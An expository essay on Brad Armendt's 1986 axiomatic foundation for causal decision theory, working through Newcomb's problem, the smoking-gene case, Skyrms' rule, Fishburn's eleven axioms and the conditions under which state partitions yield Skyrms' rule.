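# Brad Armendt's 1986 Foundation for Causal Decision Theory

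## What a foundation for causal decision theory has to deliver

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice that ranks an agent's acts by what he can expect them to bring about. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), ranks acts by their expected value given the news that the agent performs them. The two rankings usually agree, and philosophers developed CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s for the cases where they don't. For some years CDT, unlike EDT, had no proof tying its choice rule to axioms about preference. Brad Armendt's *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (1986) supplied one for the philosopher Brian Skyrms's version of CDT. Armendt had worked out the idea in his doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois at Chicago, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), by reinterpreting a theorem that Peter Fishburn had proved for a different theory.

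### Expected utility and Jeffrey's rule

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief and the values are the agent's own, so a badly misinformed person can still choose rationally.

Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, first published in 1982, adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A dinner guest can bring one bottle of wine but has forgotten whether his hosts plan chicken or beef. He gives chicken a probability of 0.6. White wine with chicken is worth 10 to him, white with beef −10, red with beef 10 and red with chicken 0. White then has an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2, and red has 0 + 4 = 4, so he should bring the red. But if the hosts tend to choose the dish to suit the bottle, chicken might have a probability of 0.9 if he brings white and 0.3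 if he brings red. White then has an expected utility of 8 and red has 7, so the probabilities used to weight the outcomes have to take account of the act.

Jeffrey's theory, the standard form of EDT, does this with conditional probabilities. It treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, things that are true or false, such as "I bring the white". A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. For an act A and a partition of possible consequences C₁, C₂ and so on, Jeffrey's rule is

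V(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A) V(A & Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ | A) is the agent's degree of belief in the consequence conditional on the act. Armendt stresses that this number measures how strongly the act is evidence for the consequence, and that it need not match any causal tendency the agent believes in. Take a coin that the agent knows to be biased 2:1, with even odds on which side the bias favours. His probability for heads, conditional on a toss, is 1/2, although he is sure that the coin's real chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. In most decisions a summary of this sort is all the agent needs.

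### Two cases where evidence and causation part

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, is the best-known case where evidential decision theory seems to mislead an agent. The agent faces a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either a million dollars or nothing. He may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast his choice, and put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that he would take only that box, but left it empty if the forecast was that he would take both. Nobody touches the boxes between then and his choice.

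| | Opaque box empty | Opaque box full |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

In Armendt's version the predictor has been right 90 percent of the time, whichever way people chose. If utility goes by the money, Jeffrey's rule gives

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

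Taking only the opaque box has a much higher conditional expected payoff than taking both, and with these payoffs it stays ahead as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes gains the agent an extra 1,000 dollars whether the opaque box is empty or full.

The smoking-gene case, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, has the same structure without the predictor. The agent believes that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. He values the pleasure of a cigarette at 2 and cancer at −1,000. Because smokers tend to have the gene, his probability of cancer is 0.74 conditional on smoking and 0.26 conditional on refraining. Jeffrey's rule gives about −738 for smoking and −260 for refraining, so he refrains to have better evidence about his genes. Armendt follows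 Allan Gibbard and William Harper in holding that the agent's mistake is to give up a pleasure for a sign of something he wants, knowing that refraining does nothing to bring it about.

### Skyrms' rule

Skyrms' repair changes a single term. Jeffrey's rule allows an agent to work in two stages, by valuing the act within each of several possible states K₁, K₂ and so on, and then averaging over the states:

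V(A) = Σⱼ P(Kⱼ | A) Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A & Kⱼ) V(Cᵢ & A & Kⱼ)

This always yields the same number as the one-stage formula. The trouble in Newcomb's problem comes from the outer weights, P(Kⱼ | A), since taking one box raises the probability that the box is full without doing anything to fill it. Skyrms puts the unconditional probabilities in their place:

U(A) = Σⱼ P(Kⱼ) Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A & Kⱼ) V(Cᵢ & A & Kⱼ)

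He calls the result the K-expectation of the act. The inner weights stay conditional on the act because, once the state is fixed, the agent takes the remaining connection between act and consequence to be causal.

Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Then

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,000(1 − p) + 1,001,000p = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 whatever p is. In the smoking case, the states are having the gene and lacking it. If the agent has the gene, smoking is worth about −843 and refraining about −845. If the agent lacks it, the values are about −153 and −155. Smoking is therefore better by roughly 2, the value of the cigarette, whatever the agent's probability of having the gene.

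The substitution is safe only for K-partitions, which describe the factors that matter to the outcome and that the agent believes are outside his influence. Chicken and beef are not such factors when the dinner hosts cook to suit the wine. A guest who is equally likely to bring either bottle still has an unconditional probability of 0.6 for chicken, and if he used that in Skyrms' rule, he would go back to the red, which is the wrong bottle.

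Other causal theorists reach the same verdicts in different ways. Gibbard and Harper weight each outcome by the probability of a counterfactual conditional, "if I did A, C would happen", so they don't need Skyrms' partition. David Lewis averages over "dependency hypotheses", which are full specifications of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on his present acts. Lewis also allows for acts that determine only the chances of an outcome. Armendt regards Lewis's theory, once filled in, as formally equivalent to Skyrms'.

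### Is a causal theory needed at all?

Many philosophers think Newcomb's problem is evidence against CDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the main argument for taking one box is that one-boxers fare better. With Armendt's predictor, one-boxers average 900,000 dollars and two-boxers average 101,000, and it is awkward for a theory of rational choice if its followers predictably end up poorer. The argument looks even stronger with a perfect predictor, because one-boxers then always get a million dollars and two-boxers always get a thousand.

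Causal theorists answer that the game rewards irrationality. The two-boxer found an empty box because of what the predictor foresaw, and taking one box would have left him with nothing. The one-boxer would have had another thousand by taking both, even if the predictor never errs. Causal theorists can also grant that it is rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition before the predictor makes the forecast, but deny that the later act is rational. The two sides disagree about whether to compare people who choose differently or the acts open to one person with the boxes as they stand, and more calculation won't settle that. Armendt sides with the two-boxers and treats their verdict as one that a good theory must reach.

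Ellery Eells was also a two-boxer, which made his challenge harder for Armendt to answer than a one-boxer's. He argued that EDT already gives the causal answers, so CDT isn't needed to get them. The idea grew out of the "tickle defense", which Eells's chapter *A general defense of PMCEU* (2016), in the reissue of his book, explains with a medical case. A lesion causes both a high cholesterol intake and hardening of the arteries. Suppose it raises the intake by causing a noticeable tickle in the taste buds, and the agent knows this. Then he can tell from the tickle whether he has the lesion. Ordering eggs benedict gives him no further evidence about his arteries, so Jeffrey's rule lets him order the dish if he likes it.

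Real cases seldom include a tickle, but Eells proposed that a rational agent always has a substitute, his knowledge of his own beliefs and desires, which became known as a "metatickle". Huttegger (2023) sets out the reasoning in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. The common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving him beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If R is a full description of those beliefs and desires, an agent who knows R already has all the evidence about the common cause that his act could provide, so P(K | A & R) = P(K | R). Jeffrey's rule and Skyrms' rule then use the same weights, and EDT favours two boxes as well. Huttegger finds a gap in the argument, because Eells's basic version leaves it unclear whether R describes the attitudes the agent starts with or the ones he forms while deliberating.

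*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) challenges a different assumption. At best, knowledge of R breaks the link between the state and the agent's choice, but Jeffrey's rule evaluates acts, and people sometimes fail to do what they have chosen. Armendt used Bas van Fraassen's variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two isolated prisoners can each rat on the other or keep quiet. Each does better by ratting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual silence to mutual ratting. They are psychological twins, so each expects the other to choose as he does. Van Fraassen added that each might slip, choosing one thing and doing the other, and that their slips are correlated although neither causes the other.

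A small calculation shows how this brings the problem back. Suppose that, once the agent knows his own R, he treats the two prisoners' choices as independent coin flips. He also thinks that, whatever they choose, there is a 5 percent chance that something makes both rat and a 5 percent chance that something keeps both silent. The other man then rats with probability 0.5 whichever option the agent chooses, but with probability 0.55 given that the agent actually rats and 0.45 given that he actually keeps quiet. The agent's act is therefore evidence about what the other man does, even though his choice is not. If the other man's silence is worth more to the agent than ten times what he gains by ratting, Jeffrey's rule favours silence, and EDT and CDT disagree again.

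To rule this out, Eells needed what Armendt calls symmetric fallibility, the condition that, given the state, slips into an act are as probable as slips out of it. In a 1986 paper, Eells and Elliott Sober defended a condition of this sort. They argued that an agent who thinks the correlation will hold whatever he decides should not regard his problem as one for rational decision theory, and that EDT's errors grow only as the problem becomes less suitable for such a theory. Armendt replied that only an extreme asymmetry makes deliberation pointless. That seems right, because the agent in the example above does what he chose 95 percent of the time, and it would be odd to say that standards of rational choice don't apply to him.

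The reply refutes the claim that EDT and CDT always agree for a rational agent, but they may still agree very often, and later work has mostly narrowed the dispute. In Huttegger's model of deliberation, the theories agree in more cases than Skyrms had thought possible. They conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in acting, which is the sort of case Armendt relied on.

### Why a theorem mattered

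CDT still needed a representation theorem to match EDT's. Such a theorem proves that any preferences obeying certain axioms fit a probability function and a utility function joined by a stated rule. This is useful because degrees of belief are hard to observe, while preferences show up in choices. Eells gives the basic idea. Suppose someone prefers a holiday to a book token, and prefers a gamble that gives him the holiday if it rains tomorrow to one that gives him the holiday if it snows, with the token as the consolation prize in both. Then he must think rain more probable than snow. From enough preferences of this kind, if they are consistent enough, a theorist can recover numerical probabilities and utilities such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility.

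Some of the axioms are necessary, meaning that the conclusion could not hold without them. For example, preferences that follow numbers must be transitive because "greater than" is transitive. Other axioms are structural and require the agent's preferences to cover a rich enough range of things. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem assumes that for every outcome there is an act that produces it whatever state the world is in, and few real sets of options meet this condition. A reader can accept the proof and still doubt that rationality requires the axioms.

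Without a representation theorem, the probabilities and utilities in "maximise K-expectation" have no established connection to the agent's preferences. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, holds that no decision theory is complete until a theorem shows what its general rule demands of particular beliefs and desires. EDT had a theorem by Ethan Bolker. Joyce thought that there was still no adequate counterpart for CDT thirteen years after Armendt's paper, and that this counted strongly against CDT.

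Eells had similarly complained that, without a theorem, Skyrms' theory had no theoretical guarantee of applying broadly. He also objected to its K-partitions, because to use the rule an agent must already have sorted the states of the world into those he can influence and those he can't, and must know which of them are causally relevant to the outcome. Eells thought this required a subtler grasp of causation than a useful decision theory should, even one that describes ideal choice. The worry has some force, because causal independence, unlike probabilistic independence, has no exact definition that everyone accepts. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* still lists this difference among the advantages of the evidential approach.

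In the early 1980s Jeffrey and Skyrms each applied the existing evidential theorem to causal choice, but Armendt points out that both had to assume somebody had already specified the right states. Their work therefore partly answers the demand for a theorem but doesn't address the demand for a way to find K-partitions.

A satisfactory foundation needs axioms that a reader can understand and accept as conditions on rational preference, without assuming that agents have an absurdly rich mental life. It must also determine the agent's probabilities uniquely. In Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences fit a family of probability functions, which matters a good deal for causal decision theory because its rule weights states by the agent's degree of belief in them. Armendt's theorem is meant to yield a single probability function, with utilities fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with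 Celsius and Fahrenheit. The resulting rule must favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking example, and it must agree with Jeffrey's rule in the ordinary decisions that Jeffrey's rule gets right.

The hardest demand is that K-partitions be identifiable from the agent's preferences, without a separate theory of causation. Armendt had reason to think this possible, because which K-partition is correct depends on what the agent believes about his situation. Newcomb's problem, for example, would give EDT no trouble if the agent lacked the causal beliefs that the story gives him. If those beliefs shape his preferences, especially his preferences under different hypotheses about the world, then it should be possible to identify the right states from those preferences.

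## Deriving probabilities and utilities from conditional preferences

Armendt uses an agent's preferences, many of them conditional, to assign numbers to his beliefs and desires. A conditional preference, written (A, B), is the agent's present preference for A under the hypothesis that B is true, and U(A, B) is its utility. For example, a man who would like to swim at the local beach this afternoon will probably like the idea less under the hypothesis that it rains there, but he will like it just as much under the hypothesis that it snows in Tibet.

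### What a conditional preference is

In (A, B), the agent supposes B and judges A as he is now. He need not believe B, and (A, B) is not the preference he would have if B were true or if he came to believe it. Armendt remarks that someone can wish for a ride on Pegasus and still wish for it under the hypothesis that Pegasus never lived.

(A, B) represents a preference for A under the hypothesis B, which differs from a preference for A and B being true together. Let M be "I have medical insurance" and H be "I am in hospital with a serious illness". The agent very much wants to be insured under the hypothesis that he is in hospital, but he still doesn't want to be in hospital under the hypothesis that he is insured. So (M, H) ranks well above (H, M), although "M and H" and "H and M" are the same proposition and must rank together. David Lewis had used conjunctions to represent conditional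 preferences. Armendt accepts that this may work for comparisons under a single hypothesis, but his own theory also needs comparisons across hypotheses.

A conditional preference also differs from a preference for the truth of the sentence "if B, then A". Armendt borrows an example from Lewis in which a fair die pays 2 dollars for a six, 1 dollar for a five and nothing otherwise. Take three propositions about the throw:

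- X: it is a 2 or a 6.
- Y: it is a 1, a 5 or a 6.
- Z: it is a 3, a 4, a 5 or a 6.

Under the hypothesis Z, X can be true only if the die shows a six, which pays 2 dollars. Y can be true with a five or a six, which pay 1.50 dollars on average. The agent therefore prefers X to Y under Z. Logicians often read "if Z, then X" as false only when Z is true and X is false. On that reading, it is true for throws of 1, 2 and 6, with an average payoff of about 67 cents. "If Z, then Y" is true for 1, 2, 5 and 6, with an average of 75 cents, so the agent prefers it to "if Z, then X", reversing the order under Z. Other readings of "if" might avoid the reversal, but Armendt finds preferences for those conditionals even harder to interpret.

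Jeffrey described a preference for a proposition as a preference for the news that it is true. Armendt often finds this helpful, but it can mislead when the hypothesis affects how likely the proposition is. Suppose an agent has entered two contests, each with a hundred contestants and the same prize. He is indifferent between losing the first and losing the second. He then supposes that he is one of two finalists in the first contest. This gives him no reason to care more about one prize than the other, so his conditional preferences stay about the same. But the news that he had lost the first contest would now be much worse, because he would lose a 1/2 chance of winning instead of a 1/100 chance.

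### Mixtures

The agent also has preferences over mixtures, which are lotteries whose outcomes are propositions. If R is "it will rain tomorrow", then 0.6R + 0.4(not-R) is a lottery with odds of 3:2 in favour of rain. Armendt suggests imagining that a powerful genie runs the lottery. The outcomes needn't exclude each other. For example, a lottery might give a 0.25 chance of the news that the White Sox win the pennant and a 0.75 chance of the news that the Cubs do. Both teams might win, so these are the odds of the genie's draw rather than the teams' chances of winning. Armendt later preferred to restrict mixing to partitions, which requires only a small change to the axioms.

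Mixtures let us measure how much an agent prefers one thing to another. If he is indifferent between Y and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of X and a 0.3 chance of Z, then Y's utility is 70 percent of the way from Z's to X's. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced this method in the 1940s. Critics object that it takes the lottery's probabilities for granted, when a theory of belief should derive all probabilities from preferences. Fishburn replies in *Subjective Expected Utility*, a 1981 review of the field, that a theorist can partly meet the objection by including the random device among the uncertain events the theory covers.

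Armendt allows mixing only under a single hypothesis. For example, the agent can rank a lottery between swimming and the cinema under the hypothesis that it rains, but he doesn't have to rank one that yields "swimming, supposing it rains" on one draw and "the cinema, supposing it is dry" on another. It is hard to see how a lottery could award a supposition as a prize.

Some earlier theories combined prospects across hypotheses. Duncan Luce and David Krantz's 1971 theory allows composite acts whose parts depend on different events. Fishburn illustrates a problem with this approach using a traveller who will go from New York to Boston by air or by bus. One event contains the states relevant to flying, and another contains those relevant to the bus. The theory values the composite act "fly or take the bus" by averaging the values of flying and taking the bus, weighted by the probabilities of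 the two events. But the weight on flying can't be the probability that he flies, since given the choice he would take the option he preferred. It also can't be the probability that some state relevant to flying obtains, because one always does.

Luce and Krantz preferred to imagine that an outside event, such as a coin toss, settles which act the traveller gets. Their theory then also includes the act of flying if the coin lands heads, given foul weather, and taking the bus if it lands tails, given fair weather. Armendt finds such composites highly unintuitive.

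Balch and Fishburn's 1974 theory instead used lotteries over pairs of acts and events, where the events could differ from pair to pair. A related theory by Balch alone shows why this is convenient. Suppose the agent is indifferent between x under the hypothesis "A or B" and a lottery that yields x under A with chance λ and x under B otherwise. Then λ is his probability for A given "A or B". Armendt gives up this convenience because he regards such lotteries as problematic and can prove his theorem without them.

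### The eleven axioms

The theorem comes from Peter Fishburn's 1973 paper *A Mixture-Set Axiomatization of Conditional Subjective Expected Utility*. In Fishburn's theory, an agent compares doing x, when assured that event A obtains, with doing y, when assured that event B obtains, where x and y are acts or lotteries over acts. Armendt replaces the acts with propositions of every kind and the assurances with hypotheses. The proof still works because it depends only on the structure of the preferences.

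Axioms 1 to 4 describe what the agent has preferences about. Under axiom 1, the propositions form a Boolean algebra, so if A and B belong to it, "not A", "A and B" and "A or B" do too. Armendt sets aside the contradictory proposition. Axiom 2 gives lotteries their usual properties. Any two prospects can go into a lottery at any odds, and a lottery whose prize is a ticket to another lottery is equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall odds. Axiom 3 extends this structure to the agent's preferences under each hypothesis. Unconditional preferences count as preferences under a tautology, a proposition that is always true. Axiom 4 puts everything into one ranking, so the agent must be able to compare being insured, supposing he is in hospital, with swimming, supposing it rains.

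Axioms 5 and 6 generalise the conditions that Israel Herstein and John Milnor used in 1953 to derive utilities from preferences over lotteries. Axiom 5 requires continuity, so that small changes in a lottery's odds don't cause jumps in its ranking. If z under B ranks between x and y under A, some lottery on x and y under A is exactly as good as z under B. Axiom 6 requires that if the agent is indifferent between x under A and z under B, and between y under A and w under B, he must also be indifferent between a fifty-fifty lottery on x and y under A and a fifty-fifty lottery on z and w under B. Together with the other axioms, this implies that he is indifferent whatever odds the two lotteries share.

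Axioms 7 and 8 concern hypotheses of the form "A or B", where A and B are incompatible. If the agent has a preference for x under A and another under B, axiom 7 requires him to have one for x under "A or B". Axiom 8 places it between the other two. For example, if he likes swimming on a sunny holiday at least as much as on a cloudy one, he must not rank swimming on a holiday that may be either above swimming on a sunny one or below swimming on a cloudy one. Axiom 9 requires only that he prefer at least one thing to another.

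Axiom 10 is much stronger. For any two incompatible hypotheses A and B, the agent must prefer some x under A to the same x under B, and some y under B to the same y under A, so no hypothesis can be so much better than another that everything ranks higher under it.

Axiom 11 applies to any three hypotheses A, B and C that exclude each other. If some x is equally good under A and under B, there must be some y for which exactly two of (y, A), (y, B) and (y, C) are equally good. Armendt's example is a lunch with a friend who will choose restaurant a, b or c. The agent may like lunch equally at all three, so lunch itself isn't such a y. But let y be "I meet my friend for lunch and pay his bill the next time we eat at c". The agent may well find y equally good whether the friend picks a or b, but better or worse if he picks c. Because y can mention one of the hypotheses, as it does here, the axiom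 is easier to satisfy than it looks.

Axioms 4 to 8 are necessary for the theorem's conclusion, while 9, 10 and 11 are structural. Fishburn gave examples showing that parts of the theorem can fail if either 10 or 11 is missing.

### How the proof works

The swimmer's afternoon shows how the axioms produce numbers. Suppose that his other option is the cinema, which he likes better when it rains.

| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Overall |
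|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | 2 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Cinema | 6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Lottery: 0.2 swimming, 0.8 cinema | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The proof begins with a theorem by Herstein and Milnor, which gives the agent a utility scale under each hypothesis. On each scale, the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The scales are not yet linked, so the 2 for swimming in the rain can't be compared with the 10 for swimming in the dry.

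Axiom 10 connects the rain scale to the dry scale. Swimming is better if it stays dry and the cinema is better if it rains, so as the odds shift from one to the other, some lottery between them must be equally good whether it rains or stays dry. In the table, this is the lottery with a 0.2 chance of swimming, and the two scales match at that point. The scales overlap around it, so by continuity they match at other points too, and axiom 6 ensures that lotteries built from matching prospects also match. Two matches at different levels are enough to convert one scale into the other, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

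The probabilities come from comparing conditional and unconditional utilities. Axiom 8 requires the overall value of swimming to lie between 2 and 10. If it is 7.6, then the weight p on rain must satisfy

7.6 = 2p + 10(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.3. To count as the agent's probability of rain, this weight has to be the same whatever prospect he considers. The lottery shows why it is. It is worth 5.2 whether or not it rains, so by axiom 8 it is worth 5.2 overall. Since the value of a lottery is an average, 0.2 × 7.6 + 0.8 × U(cinema) = 5.2, and the cinema must be worth 4.6 overall. Solving 4.6 = 6p + 4(1 − p) gives p = 0.3 again.

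The same argument works for any incompatible hypotheses B and C and any prospect x that has a place under both:

U(x, B or C) = P(B | B or C) U(x, B) + P(C | B or C) U(x, C)

In the swimming case, rain and no rain are the only possibilities, so the weights are P(rain) and P(no rain). The weight on rain is the ratio (10 − 7.6)/(10 − 2), so changing the zero or unit of the utility scale doesn't affect either weight.

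Axioms 1 to 10 yield a unique pair of weights for any two incompatible hypotheses, but the weights for different pairs might not fit together. With three restaurants, one can work out the value of x under "a, b or c" by combining a and b first and then adding c, or by combining b and c first and then adding a. The answers must agree. If the two calculations gave the restaurants different weights, subtracting one from the other would yield an equation

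k₁U(x, a) + k₂U(x, b) + k₃U(x, c) = 0

that holds for every x, where the k's are the differences in weight and add up to zero. Now let x be the plan to pay the friend's bill at c. It has the same value under a and b but a different value under c, so k₃ must be zero. That leaves k₁ = −k₂. By axiom 10 some other prospect is better under a than under b, so k₁ and k₂ must be zero too. The two calculations therefore use the same weights, and the weights obey the ordinary laws of probability. Without axiom 11 they can fail to add up, even though each of them is unique.

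Fishburn's theorem, as Armendt states it, is that any preferences satisfying the eleven axioms have a utility function U and a set of conditional probabilities P with these properties:

- The agent prefers (x, A) to (y, B) exactly when U(x, A) is greater than U(y, B).
- Under each hypothesis, the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by the odds.
- If A implies B and B implies C, then P(A | C) = P(A | B) P(B | C).
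- U and P obey the rule for "B or C" given above.

The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The theorem also gives probabilities conditional on hypotheses with probability zero, where the usual definition would require dividing by zero.

### Are the axioms reasonable?

Armendt grants that no one has a preference about every possible lottery, or can tell apart two lotteries whose odds differ by one part in a billion. Part of his answer is that the preferences are dispositions, which the agent would reveal if offered the relevant tickets or bets, so the agent needn't ever have thought about them.

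Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, raises a different problem for Axiom 4. He doubts that comparisons across hypotheses are preferences at all. He thinks that a preference compares two ways the world might be, both judged in the light of the agent's current beliefs, and that "g relative to f" is not a way the world might be. He draws an analogy with judging heights. From where he stands, a walker can compare how high one hill would look from the valley with how high another would look from the ridge, but this is different from comparing a judgement made in the valley with one made on the ridge.

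Armendt could answer that every comparison is made from the agent's own present standpoint, and the insurance example seems intelligible on those terms. But he admits that his remarks fall well short of a complete account of conditional preference, and Fishburn had also acknowledged that comparisons across events might be hard to make sense of. The proof needs these comparisons to join the separate utility scales.

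Axiom 10 is harder to defend. Armendt calls it fairly strong, and Fishburn concedes that it will sometimes fail in realistic situations. Insurance does not clearly satisfy it, even though people want insurance more when they are ill, because the utilities in the causal rule include the value of the circumstances. In the smoking case, smoking is worth far less if the agent has the gene, mainly because of the risk of cancer. If the agent values insurance in the same way, being insured in hospital is worse than being insured and healthy. Including the circumstances is also hard to reconcile with Armendt's claim that (M, H) outranks (H, M), since both describe an insured person in hospital.

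An artificial proposition may do better. If one hypothesis is that the agent lives happily for another thirty years and the other is that he dies in pain tomorrow, axiom 10 requires something that he ranks higher under the second. "Either I die in pain tomorrow or a war kills everyone else" might qualify, because the second hypothesis makes it true even without a war. This resembles Armendt's use of restaurant c in defending axiom 11. But such propositions get harder to find as the hypotheses become more detailed. If the good hypothesis also rules out wars and every other disaster the agent cares about, little remains that could make it worse than the bad one.

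Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that theories with unique probabilities get them by assuming an implausibly rich set of preferences. For any two events, the agent must have prospects that are exactly as good if one happens as if the other does. Joyce accepts that such prospects sometimes exist, but he often sees no plausible way to find them for events at opposite ends of the agent's ranking. He includes Fishburn's 1973 theory in this criticism, so it also applies to Armendt. The assumption enters through axiom 10, which, with continuity, guarantees that for any two incompatible hypotheses some lottery is equally good under both.

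Bradley's own theorem needs a similar assumption, that for any two prospects some further condition would make the first as desirable as the second. He admits this is a strong requirement but thinks it only makes the result easier to prove. Joyce had already objected to an earlier version of the assumption.

Armendt's best defence of the richness assumptions, which he gave fourteen years before Joyce's paper, is that they describe a structure into which rational preferences should be embeddable. A real agent's preferences may have many gaps, but on this view they are rational if someone could fill the gaps without breaking the axioms or changing any preference the agent already has. This is much more reasonable than demanding preferences without gaps, and it still rules out incoherent preferences.

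It also weakens the uniqueness result. Suppose the swimmer can say only that he prefers swimming if it stays dry to swimming overall, and swimming overall to swimming if it rains. One way of filling in his preferences gives rain a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.8. Each completed ranking has a unique probability function, but his actual preferences don't pick out one of them. This doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better whatever the probability that the opaque box is full. But when the best act depends on how probable the states are, Skyrms' rule may give such an agent no definite answer.

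To remedy this, Joyce adds axioms about belief itself, such as conditions on when the agent is more confident of one thing than another. He doesn't think beliefs have to show up in preferences. A Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely. Such a person would violate axiom 9, which Armendt regards as unobjectionable, and would have no preferences from which to infer those beliefs.

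## Deriving the causal rule and finding the right states

Fishburn's theorem doesn't mention acts or causes. To get a causal decision theory from it, Armendt applies its rule for "B or C" to the proposition that the agent performs an act A. By splitting off one hypothesis at a time, he extends the rule to any finite partition B₁, B₂ and so on:

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Bᵢ) U(A, Bᵢ)

The weights in this general rule are the unconditional probabilities that Skyrms wanted, and they stay unconditional even if the act influences the Bs. The other term is harder to handle, because U(A, B) can differ from the value of the conjunction of A and B. Skyrms' rule uses only the values of conjunctions, which are easier to judge, so Armendt has to show when an agent may replace U(A, B) with the value of the conjunction.

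### Supposing that one performs the act

The difference between the causal and evidential theories is easiest to see when the hypotheses are the acts themselves. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. Armendt doesn't do this calculation, but it follows from his figures. If the agent supposes that he takes both boxes, the opaque box has a 0.1 chance of being full, and U(both, both) is 101,000, as in Jeffrey's calculation.

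If he supposes that he takes one box, the chance is 0.9. He can still judge how good it would be to take both, as someone can wish for a ride on Pegasus while supposing that Pegasus never lived:

U(both, one) = 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1,001,000 = 901,000

| | Supposing he takes both | Supposing he takes one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of taking both | 101,000 | 901,000 | 501,000 |
| Value of taking one | 100,000 | 900,000 | 500,000 |

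Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 under either hypothesis, so it is better overall however likely the agent is to do it. Jeffrey's rule instead compares 101,000 with 900,000. It values each act under the hypothesis that the agent performs that act, so it uses different odds for the contents of the opaque box for the two acts.

The match with Jeffrey's figures is no accident. Dividing the hypothesis A according to the act's possible consequences gives

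U(A, A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A) U(A, A & Cᵢ)

If the Cs describe everything the agent cares about, then U(A, A & C) equals U(A & C), and the right-hand side is Jeffrey's formula for V(A). So the evidential value of an act is its value under the hypothesis that the agent performs it. EDT and CDT therefore assign an act the same value exactly when that hypothesis doesn't change the act's value.

Armendt thinks this is what happens in ordinary decisions. A voter who wants a candidate to win wants it just as much under the hypothesis that she wins. But he concedes in a note that his own example of going swimming is debatable. If the agent tends to swim when conditions are good, supposing that he swims suggests good conditions and makes swimming more attractive. V and U then differ slightly even for this ordinary act, though they may still recommend the same choice. In such cases, Armendt advises using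 Skyrms' rule, with the conditions for swimming as the states.

### From the general rule to Skyrms' rule

Let ~ mean that the agent is indifferent between two things. Armendt obtains Skyrms' rule for any states K and consequences C that meet two conditions:

1. (A, K) ~ (A, A & K)
2. (A, A & K & C) ~ A & K & C

The first condition requires that, once the agent has supposed K, also supposing that he does A makes no difference to how good A looks. In the smoking case, supposing that he smokes makes smoking look worse only because it suggests that he has the gene. If he has already supposed that he has the gene, smoking is worth about −843 to him, and also supposing that he smokes doesn't change that value. Armendt shows that, when K leaves open whether the agent does A, the condition is equivalent to (A, A & K) ~ (A, not-A & K). In the smoking case, this means that once the agent has supposed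 that he has the gene, smoking looks equally good to him whether he also supposes that he smokes or that he refrains.

The second condition requires the conjunction of act, state and consequence to be detailed enough to cover everything that gives the act its value, so that nothing is left for the hypothesis to affect. If the agent cares about the act for its own sake, the conjunction includes that too.

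With these conditions the derivation is short. The general rule gives U(A) = Σⱼ P(Kⱼ) U(A, Kⱼ), and the first condition lets the agent replace U(A, Kⱼ) with U(A, A & Kⱼ). He can then divide that hypothesis by consequences, as before:

U(A, A & Kⱼ) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A & Kⱼ) U(A, A & Kⱼ & Cᵢ)

By the second condition, the last term equals U(A & Kⱼ & Cᵢ). Putting the pieces together yields Skyrms' rule:

U(A) = Σⱼ P(Kⱼ) Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A & Kⱼ) U(A & Kⱼ & Cᵢ)

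In Newcomb's problem, "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty" satisfy both conditions. The agent in the table gives each a probability of 0.5, so taking both boxes is worth 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000, the same as before.

### Partitions that fail the test

Skyrms' rule gives Jeffrey's values again, 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, if the states are instead "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". These states look suitable because they are probabilistically independent of the agent's act, since the predictor is 90 percent reliable whichever act he chooses. A contributor to the online discussion *Decision theory and partition dependence* uses this partition to show that applying the causal formula blindly can reverse its advice. The contributor attributes the reversal to the act's effect on whether the prediction is right, even though the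 act has no effect on the prediction itself.

Armendt's first condition excludes the partition into right and wrong predictions without mentioning causes. Under the hypothesis that the prediction is right, the agent is still equally likely to take one box or both, so the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and taking both is worth 501,000. If he adds the hypothesis that he takes both, the box must be empty and the value drops to 1,000. The condition requires these two values to be equal, so the partition fails. The general rule still works with these states. Taking both is also worth 501,000 under the hypothesis that the prediction is wrong, so the average is 0.9 × 501,000 + 0.1 × 501,000 = 501,000.

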